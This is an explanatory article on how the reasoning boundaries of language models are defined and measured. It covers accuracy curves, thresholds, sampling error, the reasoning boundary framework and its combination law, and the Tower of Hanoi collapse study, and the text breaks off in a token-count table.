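# The reasoning boundary of a language model: how it is defined and measured by problem difficulty, and what accuracy curves can and cannot show

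## How a boundary is read from an accuracy curve

The reasoning boundary of a language model is the highest difficulty at which the model still solves a chosen share of problems. To find it, researchers give the model problems of rising difficulty and plot the share it solves at each level. The resulting accuracy curve usually starts near 100% on easy problems and ends near zero on hard ones, and the boundary is the difficulty at which the curve falls to the chosen share. *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reasoning boundary"; other researchers use the terms "collapse threshold" or "time horizon".

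Forecasts of AI progress and decisions about safety rely on claims that a model cannot do something, and reasoning boundaries are part of the evidence for such claims. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5.5 bases its risk assessment partly on the judgment that the model is far from able to substitute for the company's research scientists and engineers.

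A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each new token, it computes a probability for every candidate, and the software running the model draws one. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software takes the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a larger chance. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, sometimes even at temperature zero. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string, and repeated part of the test five times on ten of them. They could set only one of the ten to temperature zero. Whether that model got a question right still matched between runs only about as often as it would if each run were an independent draw.

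Many models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before it answers.

### Four choices behind a boundary

An experimenter has to settle four things before there is a boundary to report.

The difficulty parameter is the quantity that makes the problems harder, such as the number of disks in a puzzle or steps in a calculation. Many tasks have more than one. *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of synthetic reasoning problems, has separate controls for the length of a problem, its intrinsic difficulty and the density of irrelevant material. A boundary measured along one of these parameters holds only for the values at which the experimenter fixed the others.

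The threshold is the accuracy that counts as success. The curve doesn't determine which value to use. Someone who will act on every answer unchecked may want 99%, while someone who can easily check answers may accept 10%. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave logic problems to five models and treated accuracies between 30% and 90% as each model's "capability frontier". They call this band an ad hoc rule for their own study.

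The test condition includes the prompt, the tools the model may use, the limit on output tokens, the sampling temperature, and the number of answers the model may give. These can greatly change the measured boundary. In Dai and Fan's counting test, one model correctly counted up to 89 letters when they were separated by commas, but only up to 19 when they were separated by section signs. Another model's boundary was between 320 and 424 items with a limit of 8,192 output tokens, but appeared to be between 39 and 65 with a limit of 128. The model had started to write out its counting in prose, and the lower limit cut off its replies before it gave an answer.

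Finally, the experimenter needs a rule for turning the curve into one number. This is nearly a formality when the curve falls smoothly and steadily, but measured curves often don't.

### The logistic curve

A common approach is to fit a smooth S-shaped curve to the measured accuracies and read the boundary off the fit. The usual choice is the logistic curve. It gives the probability *p* of solving a problem of difficulty *d* as

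$$p(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d - d_{50})}}$$

Two numbers determine the curve's shape. The midpoint, $d_{50}$, is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, since the exponent is zero there and *p* is 1/2. The slope parameter, *k*, sets how fast accuracy falls around the midpoint. At the midpoint, the curve drops by *k*/4 per level, so *k* = 1 means a loss of about 25 percentage points per level. The fall from 90% to 10% takes about 4.4/*k* levels, which is a gentle decline over more than four levels when *k* = 1 but looks like a collapse when *k* = 4, because it takes little more than one level.

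For any threshold *q*, solving the equation for *d* gives the boundary:

$$d_q = d_{50} - \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The midpoint alone is therefore not enough to rank two models. Suppose model A has a midpoint of 5 and *k* = 2, and model B has a midpoint of 6 and *k* = 0.5. B has the higher boundary at a 50% threshold (6 to 5), but A has the higher one at 90% (3.9 to 1.6), because B's accuracy starts to fall earlier and falls more slowly. *On-Policy Residual Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a general version of this point for a related curve, with decoding speed in place of difficulty. The ratio between two systems is the same at every accuracy level only if their curves share both a shape and a plateau, the accuracy from which each curve starts to fall. Otherwise, a claim such as "twice as fast" or "twice as far" must include the accuracy level at which it holds.

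The formula also requires accuracy to start at 100%, end at zero and never rise in between. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses gets half right, so the curve flattens near 50% and a 50% threshold is uninformative.

### A worked example

Suppose a model attempts 25 problems at each of eight levels, with these invented results:

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
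| Solved, of 25 | 25 | 24 | 23 | 15 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 96% | 92% | 60% | 72% | 40% | 8% | 0% |

The curve is non-monotone because accuracy dips at level 4 and recovers at level 5. With a threshold of 70%, the last level that passes is level 5, at 72%. The last level before the first failure is level 3, because the model fails at level 4. Both rules are reasonable readings of "the difficulty at which the model starts to fail", but they give boundaries two levels apart on the same data.

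A logistic fit uses all eight results at once. The curve that makes them most probable has a midpoint of 5.2 and a *k* of about 1.06. Changing the threshold moves all three readings, though not together:

| Threshold | Last level that passes | Last level before the first failure | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 5.2 |
| 10% | 6 | 6 | 7.3 |

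So the same model, on the same 200 problems, has a boundary anywhere from 3 to 7.3. At the 10% threshold, the fit places the boundary above level 7, although the model solved only 8% of the problems at level 7, because a smooth curve cannot follow the sudden drop after level 6. Repeating an analysis at a second threshold is a simple precaution. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) fits its scaling exponents at both 85% and 90%. The exponents rise slightly, from 1.05 to 1.10 in the simplest of five logical settings and from 2.60 to 2.73 in the richest, and the order of the settings stays the same.

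Real data also show dips and recoveries like the one at level 4, and some are much larger. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a small reasoning model solved 4.5% of low-difficulty problems in Swahili and 35.7% of medium-difficulty ones. On the medium-difficulty problems, it had almost entirely stopped reasoning and answering in Swahili, and its accuracy probably rose because it switched to a language it handles better. A rule that stops at the first failure would have put this model's boundary below the easiest level. *CogniLoad* also reports a U-shaped accuracy curve, with error bars narrow enough that chance is unlikely to explain the shape.

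Dai and Fan describe another weakness of stopping at the first failure, which is that the position of the first error depends on how many problems the experimenter tries. If a model gets 1% of problems wrong at every length, its first error comes, on average, at the hundredth problem. That is length 100 if the experimenter tests every length, and length 1,000 if she tests every tenth length. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the model gave exact answers again somewhere above its first error.

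They therefore fit two accuracy rates to the whole record, one above 50% up to a cutoff and one below 50% beyond it, and choose the cutoff that makes the record most probable. On the invented data, this puts the boundary at level 5, with 84% accuracy up to that level and 16% beyond it. The method suits abrupt drops in accuracy, which they found in counting. When accuracy declines gradually, the method still returns a single cutoff, which doesn't show the slope.

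### Sampling error

All of this treats the measured accuracies as exact. With 25 attempts per level they are far from it.

A model that fails all 25 attempts may still succeed sometimes. If its true success rate is *p*, the probability of 25 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 11%, which is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate. The uncertainty is wider in the middle of the curve, where 13 successes in 25, a measured accuracy of 52%, are compatible with any true rate from about 31% to 72% (the exact two-sided 95% interval).

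The usual error bar is based on the standard error $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the measured accuracy and *n* the number of attempts. This formula gives zero when the measured accuracy is 0% or 100%, so a plot shows no uncertainty at 0%, where researchers look for collapse. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 13 successes in 25 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 33.5% to 70%, slightly narrower than the exact interval, which is conservative. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives much the same advice for right-or-wrong data, recommending the Wilson interval or the closely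 related Jeffreys interval.

In the worked example, the model solved 15 problems at level 4, where accuracy dips, and 18 at level 5. The difference of 12 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 13, so the model may be no better at level 5 than at level 4. One more mistake at level 5 would have lowered its accuracy there to 68%, below the 70% threshold, and moved "the last level that passes" from 5 to 3. Estimating a true rate of 50% to within five points either way takes about 385 attempts at that level.

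Another check is to repeat the whole measurement. Dai and Fan found that one scan of a model could differ from the others by 20 to 30%, and they do not interpret differences of that size between two models.

### What a failure supports

More attempts narrow the error bars, but only for the prompt, token limit and model tested. Someone who reports a boundary may be making any of three claims, which need quite different evidence: that the model failed at this difficulty under these conditions, that it would fail under any reasonable conditions, or that no model of its kind could succeed.

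Enough attempts and a full record will support the claim about the test as run. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) say the record should include at least the model, the date, the means of access, the complete prompt, and the settings, including temperature and token limits.

Before claiming that the model would fail under any reasonable conditions, researchers have to look for conditions under which it succeeds. Argyle and colleagues point out that one success is enough to show that a capacity may exist, but one failure does not show that it is missing, since the cause may be a poor prompt. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, its expression on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because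 she does not understand the wording of the question.

Sourav and Balwani's experiment shows how much a model's measured accuracy can depend on the prompt. They gave Llama3-70B, a model from 2024, logical formulas that no assignment of true and false can satisfy, and it recognised 13.3% of them as unsatisfiable. When asked to try again carefully, it recognised 10%. When told to split the problem into cases and search for contradictions, it recognised 85%. However, every formula in the set was unsatisfiable and only the verdict counted, so some of the gain may have come from the prompt making the model more likely to answer "unsatisfiable" whatever the formula.

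Measured boundaries at least partly reflect real differences between models. Dai and Fan ran their counting test on 16 models with 11 ways of writing the string. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the boundary (on a logarithmic scale), and the way of writing the string for only 6%. Among six models of similar ability, the shares were 39% and 30%. A boundary can therefore separate a strong model from a weak one quite reliably, but its exact value and the ranking of similar models depend on the test.

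Safety arguments usually need the claim that a model would fail under any reasonable conditions. *Safety Cases* (2024) calls this an inability argument, and one of its premises is that the model still fails after fine-tuning (further training) on the tasks in question. In practice the evidence can be much weaker. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research because it could not easily do the jobs of entry-level researchers. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, in which the lowest probability they could choose on the crucial question was "below 50%". *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with the conclusion on other grounds but judged the report's evidence inadequate.

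It is harder still to show that no language model could succeed. That requires either a proof about what such models can compute, or failures across many models and an explanation that would also apply to new ones. Every model with a measurable boundary in Dai and Fan's study lost count at or before 627 items, but they note that no theoretical result predicts or rules out exact counting at any length. Published work often draws general conclusions anyway. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that 52.5% of the abstracts it audited, all from papers that tested particular models, state their conclusions about "AI" in general. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off.

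## The reasoning boundary framework: arithmetic, planning steps and a rule for combining limits

Chen and colleagues introduced the term "reasoning boundary" in 2024, along with a formal definition and a framework for using it. The framework divides problems into three zones by accuracy and includes a formula, the combination law, for estimating the limit on a task that needs several abilities at once. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI model that later ones have surpassed, so its scores are now useful only as examples of the method. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *RBF++*, revised the formulas and extended the framework to reasoning models and to questions with images.

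### Three versions of the definition

For a model *m*, a task *t* and a threshold $K_1$, the 2024 definition is

$$\mathcal{B}_{Acc=K_1}(t\mid m)=\sup_d\,\{\,d \mid Acc(t\mid d,m)=K_1\,\}$$

Here $Acc(t\mid d,m)$ is the model's accuracy on problems of difficulty *d*. The set in braces contains every difficulty at which accuracy is exactly $K_1$, and "sup" (supremum) means the upper end of that set. If the accuracy curve is smooth and falls steadily from 100% to zero, the set contains only the difficulty at which the curve crosses $K_1$.

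Measured curves consist of separate points, and often none of them is exactly at the threshold. In the previous section's worked example, no level has an accuracy of exactly 90%, so the definition gives no boundary at that threshold.

*RBF++* replaces the equals sign with "at most" ($\le K_1$), although the text beside the formula describes the greatest difficulty at which accuracy "exceeds" the threshold. On a falling curve, accuracy is at most $K_1$ at the crossing point and at every difficulty beyond it, so the set has no upper end and the boundary is infinite. If only the tested levels are counted, the boundary in the worked example is 8, the hardest level, where the model solved nothing. This is almost certainly a misprint, but anyone who programs the formula as printed will get the hardest level tested instead of the model's limit.

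Yang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *QM-ToT*, adapted the definition to medical exam questions and wrote "at least" ($\ge K_1$), which is the same as the earlier rule "last level that passes". It is the only one of the three formulas that both works on measured data and matches the papers' verbal descriptions.

In the 2024 appendix, Chen and colleagues use yet another procedure, a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of difficulties and keeps the half that should contain the boundary. On a non-monotone curve, it can keep the wrong half. They look for the difficulty at which the running average, meaning accuracy on all problems below that difficulty, is close to 90%. In the worked example, the running average is 96% through level 3 and 87% through level 4, so this boundary lies close to the other readings. They describe the search only for the 90% line. At 10%, it would put the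 boundary far too high, because the model solved 117 of the 200 problems, and even if it failed everything harder, its running average would not fall to 10% until about level 47.

### The three zones

The framework calls problems "completely feasible" for a model if its accuracy on them is above 90%, "completely infeasible" if it is below 10%, and "partially feasible" otherwise. The two thresholds are conventions, and the paper does not argue for them over alternatives such as 95% and 5%.

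Chen and colleagues looked for the zones in arithmetic by giving GPT-3.5-Turbo bare calculations with random whole numbers, using the size of the numbers as the difficulty parameter. In multiplication, accuracy was above 90% for results up to 220,000 and below 10% for results above 2 million. They put the limit for addition and subtraction at around 10¹⁵.

The fall in multiplication accuracy looks gradual when plotted against the product, where it spans nearly 1.8 million values, but sudden when plotted against the number of digits, where it spans less than one digit. A logistic curve with the same drop on the digit scale would have a *k* of about 4.6 per digit.

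In the planning test, the model wrote solution plans for word problems, and annotators judged whether each plan was correct, ignoring arithmetic errors. More than 90% of plans were correct for problems with fewer than two steps, and less than 10% for problems with more than four. The 90% zone therefore contained only one-step problems, which need little planning. Plans written as program code were correct more often but showed the same three zones.

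The paper argues that the zones reflect something in the model itself. Part of the evidence comes from majority voting, in which the model solves a problem several times and the most common answer counts. Voting clearly raised accuracy in the middle zone but had no effect in the infeasible zone, where accuracy was about 9.5%. However, voting would produce much the same pattern even if the accuracy curve were perfectly smooth. If a model is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are scattered, the right answer is still the most common one. At 9.5%, some wrong answer will usually be more common. The label "infeasible" is also too strong for problems that the model solves on nearly one attempt in ten.

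Every open model tested in 2024, including versions of Llama, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, had a 90% boundary of zero, meaning that none reached 90% accuracy even on the easiest problems. Chen and colleagues considered this the main difference between the open and closed models of the time. But a model with a boundary of zero might solve 89% of the easiest problems or only 30%. An error unrelated to difficulty could also produce a zero, for example if the grader could not read the format of one reply in nine.

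The gains measured in reasoning models depend heavily on the choice of threshold. In 2024, the 90% boundary of OpenAI's o1 was almost three times that of the other models, which the researchers credited to its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and longer reasoning. *RBF++* then tested newer reasoning models on a harder problem set. It compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, the model from which it was trained, and found that reinforcement learning had raised the 10% boundary about a hundredfold but hardly moved the 90% boundary. OpenAI's o3-mini gained mainly at 10%, while DeepSeek-R1 improved more evenly. The paper uses this difference to explain why DeepSeek-R1 did better on medium-difficulty mathematics and o3-mini did as well or better on competition problems.

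### The combination law

A word problem needs both a plan and correct arithmetic, and a model may be much better at one than the other. The combination law estimates the boundary for the whole task from the boundaries for its parts. For calculation (*c*) and planning (*p*) it is

$$\mathcal{B}(c,p)=\frac{1}{\dfrac{N_1}{\mathcal{B}(c)-b_1}+\dfrac{N_2}{\mathcal{B}(p)-b_2}}$$

$\mathcal{B}(c)$ and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ are the model's boundaries for calculation alone and planning alone, at the same threshold. The offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$ shift the starting point of each scale, and the weights $N_1$ and $N_2$ set how much each ability counts. Each fraction represents the burden that one limited ability puts on the task, and it grows as that ability's boundary falls. The law adds the fractions and takes the reciprocal.

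Suppose the boundaries are 10 for calculation and 6 for planning, with weights of 1 and no offsets. The combined boundary is 1/(1/10 + 1/6) = 3.75, lower than either. Doubling the calculation boundary to 20 would raise it to 4.6, and doubling the planning boundary to 12 would raise it to 5.5, so improving the weaker ability helps more. If the model gets a calculator that never fails, the calculation boundary becomes infinite and its fraction becomes zero. The combined boundary is then 6, and only better planning can raise it further.

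Chen and colleagues call this a weighted harmonic mean. With both weights at one half, the formula gives the ordinary harmonic mean, which is 7.5 for boundaries of 10 and 6. The combined boundary would then be higher than the weaker ability's boundary of 6, and a calculator would raise it to 12. Whether the whole task is harder than its hardest part therefore depends on the weights.

The weights also have to convert the two boundaries to a common scale. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 90% boundaries were about 220,000 for multiplication, measured by the size of the product, and about 2 for planning, measured in steps. With equal weights, the burden of calculation would be 1/220,000 and that of planning 1/2, so arithmetic would make almost no difference. For the two to count equally, $N_1$ would have to be about 110,000 times $N_2$. Nobody has an independent way to tell how large a product is as hard as one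 extra planning step, so the weights have to be estimated from the model's results on the combined task, which are what the law is supposed to explain.

### A prediction or a fit

The researchers fit the weights and offsets on a development set or, where there is none, on 20% of the test data. They then keep these constants fixed for that task and style of prompt, and locate each boundary by searching on the model's performance. This leaves the law to predict mostly the shape of the line between problems the model can solve and problems it can't. That line is a hyperbola when product size is plotted against the number of steps, so the more steps a problem has, the smaller the products the model can handle. The hyperbola's three adjustable numbers are a limit on each axis and a curvature.

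Chen and colleagues report that the lines for 90% and 10% match the measured accuracies in compound arithmetic, word problems, and questions that require combining several facts, where they measure the difficulty of the knowledge by the number of named entities. The match is some evidence for the formula, because both lines have to use the same constants. However, the researchers judge the match from plots, without a measure of error, and do not test a rival formula. For example, the weaker ability alone could set the limit, or the success rates for planning and arithmetic could be multiplied. Either formula would also give a line along which more steps leave room for less calculation.

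The mathematical derivation in the appendix doesn't settle the matter. It starts from the reasonable premise that if one ability becomes unlimited, only the others matter. But the equation meant to express this premise takes each ability in turn as unlimited and adds up the boundaries that remain, so boundaries of 10 and 6 give a combined boundary of 16. The next step produces the harmonic form by applying the same sum to the reciprocals of the boundaries, which doesn't follow from the equation before it.

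The 2024 formula for *n* abilities also multiplies the sum of the burdens by *n* − 1, which changes nothing for two abilities but doubles the sum for three. Adding a third, unlimited ability to the example above would therefore lower the combined boundary from 3.75 to 1.875, which contradicts the premise that this ability adds no burden.

*RBF++* drops the extra factor and offers a new derivation. It defines the difficulties of the parts as additive and the boundary as the reciprocal of difficulty, so the harmonic form follows directly from the definitions. Experiments are needed to show whether the difficulties of planning and calculation actually add up. In the checklist attached to the 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues call the law "more of an empirical formula", which seems right.

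The researchers checked the combination law mainly on OpenAI's models. The 2024 abstract mentions 27 models, the appendix lists 25, and *RBF++* reports 38, but for most of these the researchers only compared each model's boundary with its accuracy on standard mathematics benchmarks. They found that the two rise together. Both measure mathematical accuracy, so they would be expected to agree whatever the rule for combining abilities.

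### Abilities without a scale

An experimenter can count steps and digits. It is much less clear how to measure how hard a picture is to interpret, or how much chemistry a question requires. *RBF++* assumes that an ability of this kind puts the same burden on every problem in a data set, and replaces its fraction with a constant, *z*:

$$\mathcal{B}(p,o,v)=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\mathcal{B}(p)}+\dfrac{1}{\mathcal{B}(o)}+z}$$

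Here *p* is planning, *o* is the operations within each step, and *v* is the ability with no scale. The boundaries now include the weights and offsets. To estimate *z*, the researchers ask the model to answer without a chain of thought. They reason that a direct answer involves no planning or intermediate operations, so its accuracy depends only on *v*. If the boundaries are 10 and 6 and *z* is 0.1, the combined boundary is 2.7.

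The constant makes the formula usable, but it creates problems. If problems with more steps also tend to have more complicated diagrams, errors of perception will be counted as planning errors. The constant can also be set to fit almost any result. In the example, a measured boundary of 3 fits a *z* of 0.07, a boundary of 2 fits a *z* of 0.23, and some value of *z* will fit any boundary below 3.75. *RBF++* presents it as an advantage that leaving out an ability changes only the constant, but this also means that a poor match would not count against the law unless *z* came from an independent measurement. The direct answers are a step in that direction, but they give a percentage, which still needs converting into a burden, and a model that answers directly may still do some planning and calculation internally, without writing it down.

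The paper tests the assumption on science questions with images, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, and again reports that the 90% and 10% lines fit. Having the model write programs helps with text problems, but on image questions it did worse than ordinary chain of thought, with 7% more errors in individual steps. The paper uses the framework to explain this, saying that code improves planning but not the operations within each step, which here include reading the image. That may well be correct, but the framework could have been used just as easily to explain a success, by saying that code had raised the planning boundary.

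### Whose boundary moved

To test the framework on word problems, Chen and colleagues built BIGGSM, a set of 610 problems with between 1 and 16 steps and with calculations of very different sizes. GPT-4 drafted the templates, and people corrected them and checked the finished problems. GPT-3.5-Turbo then attempted the set in several ways:

| Method | What changes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Nothing (the baseline) | 57.0% |
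| Least-to-most | The model first splits the problem into sub-questions | 58.3% |
| Complex chain of thought | The examples in the prompt have more steps | 59.8% |
| Minimum acceptable reasoning path | The prompt limits the work in each step | 64.4% |
| Tool use | A tool does the arithmetic | 71.6% |
| Program of thought | The model writes a program, and a computer runs it | 78.3% |

The law accounts for the gain from tools by treating the calculation boundary as infinite. That boundary describes the model and calculator together, since GPT-3.5-Turbo itself did not get better at multiplication. Having the model write programs adds another 6.6 percentage points, which the paper attributes to better planning because code expresses the logic more clearly than prose. This second gain more closely reflects the model's own ability, although it appears only when the model is allowed to write code.

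The "minimum acceptable reasoning path" prompt uses no tool. It instructs the model to do as much as it can in each step, up to five operations, and to keep multiplications below 150,000. Chen and colleagues describe this as adapting the solution to an unchanged boundary. But they define the boundary as the difficulty at which accuracy meets the threshold, and the prompt raised accuracy on the same problems. They do state in the appendix that a boundary is fixed only for a given model, task and type of prompt, although their formula includes only the model and the task.

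Each of these scores is an average over easy and hard problems, not a boundary, and a different mixture of problems would give a different average. GPT-3.5-Turbo got less than 10% of plans right on problems with more than four steps. If a right answer requires a right plan, a score of 57% is possible only if at least half of BIGGSM's problems have four steps or fewer.

The medical adaptation used another language model as the outside help. Yang and colleagues tested compressed models on questions from the United States medical licensing exam. Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 59.2% with majority voting and 60.8% with a search through a tree of possible reasoning paths. Its accuracy rose to 69.5% when DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, also scored the paths, so most of the improvement came with the help of a much larger model.

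Yang and colleagues make a useful correction to the zones for their multiple-choice questions, replacing the 10% line with the accuracy of random guessing, 20 to 25%. However, they also sort the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own accuracy on them. This defines difficulty by accuracy, so the model is certain to do well on the easy questions and badly on the hard ones. The sorting also complicates comparisons between methods. Some questions count as hard because the model was unlucky on them, and its accuracy on those will tend to rise under any second method.

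### Whether models can sense their own boundary

Chen and colleagues also claim that a language model has "self-awareness" of its boundary. They asked the model to invent problems and solve them, and more than 65% of what it produced fell in its own 90% zone. A simpler explanation is that training data contains many textbook problems with few steps and small numbers, so models tend both to write such problems and to solve them well. The experiment has no control to separate the two explanations, such as asking for problems that the model would barely fail to solve. According to a caption in *RBF++*, the few samples in the infeasible zone were all special cases such as 25,000 × 1,000, which are easy despite the large product. So the model had produced no truly infeasible problems, and product size was a poor measure of difficulty for those that looked infeasible.

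A more direct method is to ask a model how likely it is to succeed and then check whether it does. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) did this with 1,140 Python programming tasks in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*. Every model they tested was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, though successive Claude models from Anthropic did improve.

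In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered the models a series of nine paid contracts. A model earned a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed, and it had an even chance of being able to do each task. After seeing their own failures, some models accepted fewer contracts and made more money, but all of them still estimated their chances at above 50%. On longer software tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every action. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and reasoning models did no better than others.

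A model's internal activity might carry more information than its stated estimates. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Self-Awareness of Large Reasoning Models' Capability Boundaries*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of four reasoning models, recorded after each model had read a question but before it began to reason. The classifiers predicted whether the model would answer correctly with 97 to 99% accuracy. But most of the questions were either grade-school problems (about 1,500) or from Humanity's Last Exam (about 1,500), a set written to be extremely hard. For QwQ-32B, a classifier that only recognised which set a question came from would be right about 94% of the time. For the smallest model the figure is 84%, which leaves more room for a real signal.

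Zhang and colleagues also counted confident and uncertain phrases in the models' written reasoning on competition problems. In all four models, the final answer was wrong whenever uncertain phrases outnumbered confident ones, although this rests on at most a few dozen cases per model. None of the models declined to answer any of the problems it got wrong, even when a prompt encouraged it to respond that a problem was too hard. The researchers had to detect the excess of uncertain phrases from outside the model and interrupt it, which cut the tokens spent on such problems by up to 94%.

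A signal of this kind may also come from the question rather than from any self-awareness in the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a classifier that uses a model's internal states with others that use only the visible text, 48 tokens into the reasoning. The internal-state classifier predicted better than a simple word-count method, but not better than every text-based classifier. A fine-tuned language model given the text also outperformed the word counts. If an outsider can predict from the same text which questions the model will get right, the prediction is not evidence of self-awareness.

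Models can also be trained to judge their own boundary. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Aware First, Think Less*, had a model attempt each training problem several times and rewarded it for correctly judging whether its accuracy on that problem was above 90%. Training changes which problems the model can solve, so they kept measuring its accuracy throughout. The trained model used 49% fewer tokens with little overall loss of accuracy, though its accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 92.4% to 88.1%. The training also directly rewarded short answers on problems the model had mastered, so the reduction in tokens doesn't show how well the model had learned to judge itself.

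## Tower of Hanoi: did reasoning models stop reasoning at eight disks?

The combination law treats planning and calculation as separate abilities with separate limits. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle comes close to isolating calculation, because its plan is short, well known and the same for any number of disks. Nearly all the difficulty lies in carrying out the plan without a mistake.

The puzzle became the most widely discussed test of a reasoning boundary in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, reported that reasoning models' accuracy on it collapsed at around eight disks. The study suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". It later appeared at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and its revised version answers the main criticisms in an appendix.

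### The puzzle and the experiment

The puzzle has three pegs. The first holds a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time from the top of a stack to another peg and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The goal is to rebuild the stack on the third peg.

To move *N* disks, the player first moves the upper *N* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk to the third peg, and finally moves the *N* − 1 on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves, *M*, therefore follows the rule

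$$M(N) = 2M(N-1) + 1, \qquad M(1) = 1,$$

which gives $M(N) = 2^N - 1$. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the work. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, and ten take 1,023.

Apple's researchers wanted problems whose difficulty they could control and whose answers models were less likely to have seen in training. Besides Tower of Hanoi, they used Checker Jumping (two rows of checkers swap places), River Crossing and Blocks World. The Hanoi prompt stated the rules, showed a solution for three disks and asked for the complete list of moves, each giving the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The models had no tools.

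The researchers mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, a related model without long reasoning. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. They analysed 25 samples per model at each difficulty level, at temperature 1, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per reply.

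A filter first removed replies that did not follow the requested format. A simulator then played through each remaining list of moves. It accepted solutions longer than the minimum but failed any attempt that contained an illegal move or ended in the wrong position. A list with 254 correct moves and one illegal move therefore received no credit.

### Three regimes and a collapse

Shojaee and colleagues found three regimes across the four puzzles. On easy problems, the standard models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-difficulty problems, the reasoning models did better. On hard problems, both kinds scored zero, even when the researchers gave the standard models enough extra attempts to use as many tokens as the reasoning models.

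In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning was nearly perfect at five disks. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The researchers also extracted the trial solutions that Claude wrote in its reasoning. With up to four disks, it often found a correct solution early and then wrote wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later solutions were slightly better than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost none were correct.

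The models at first used more reasoning tokens as the number of disks increased, but they used fewer as accuracy approached zero, even though most replies were far below the token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. The paper interprets the drop as a limit on how far reasoning can scale, which is where the idea that the models "stopped reasoning" comes from.

Token counts are weak evidence for that idea in this puzzle, because the plan for ten disks is no longer than the plan for five. The prompt also required the models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their reasoning. The count may therefore partly measure how much of the list a model writes out before answering. A model that stopped drafting long lists would use fewer tokens even if it understood the plan just as well.

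In another experiment, the researchers put the recursive procedure into the prompt as pseudocode, so that the model only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed, and it still collapsed at about the same point. The researchers found this surprising because finding a solution should take more work than following one. But the procedure is in many textbooks, and if the models had already learned it, the pseudocode gave them no new information.

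Apple replied to this objection by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again the pseudocode did not help. But the Hanoi pseudocode produces each move directly, while the Checker Jumping pseudocode is a search with backtracking, in which the model has to try possible moves and retreat from dead ends without being given the moves that lead to the goal. Following it by hand can take far more steps than the solution contains, so the second experiment is weak evidence of whether models can carry out steps they have been given.

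### Was the answer too long to write?

The first prominent objection was that the models had run out of room. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote, originally assumed that a model had to write out the whole list again at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption the 64,000 tokens would run out at around seven disks, very close to the observed collapse. Other readers pointed out that models do not work this way on large puzzles and go straight to the final list. Lawsen corrected the estimate, using ten tokens per move, and now puts the limit at 12 to 13 disks:

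| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |

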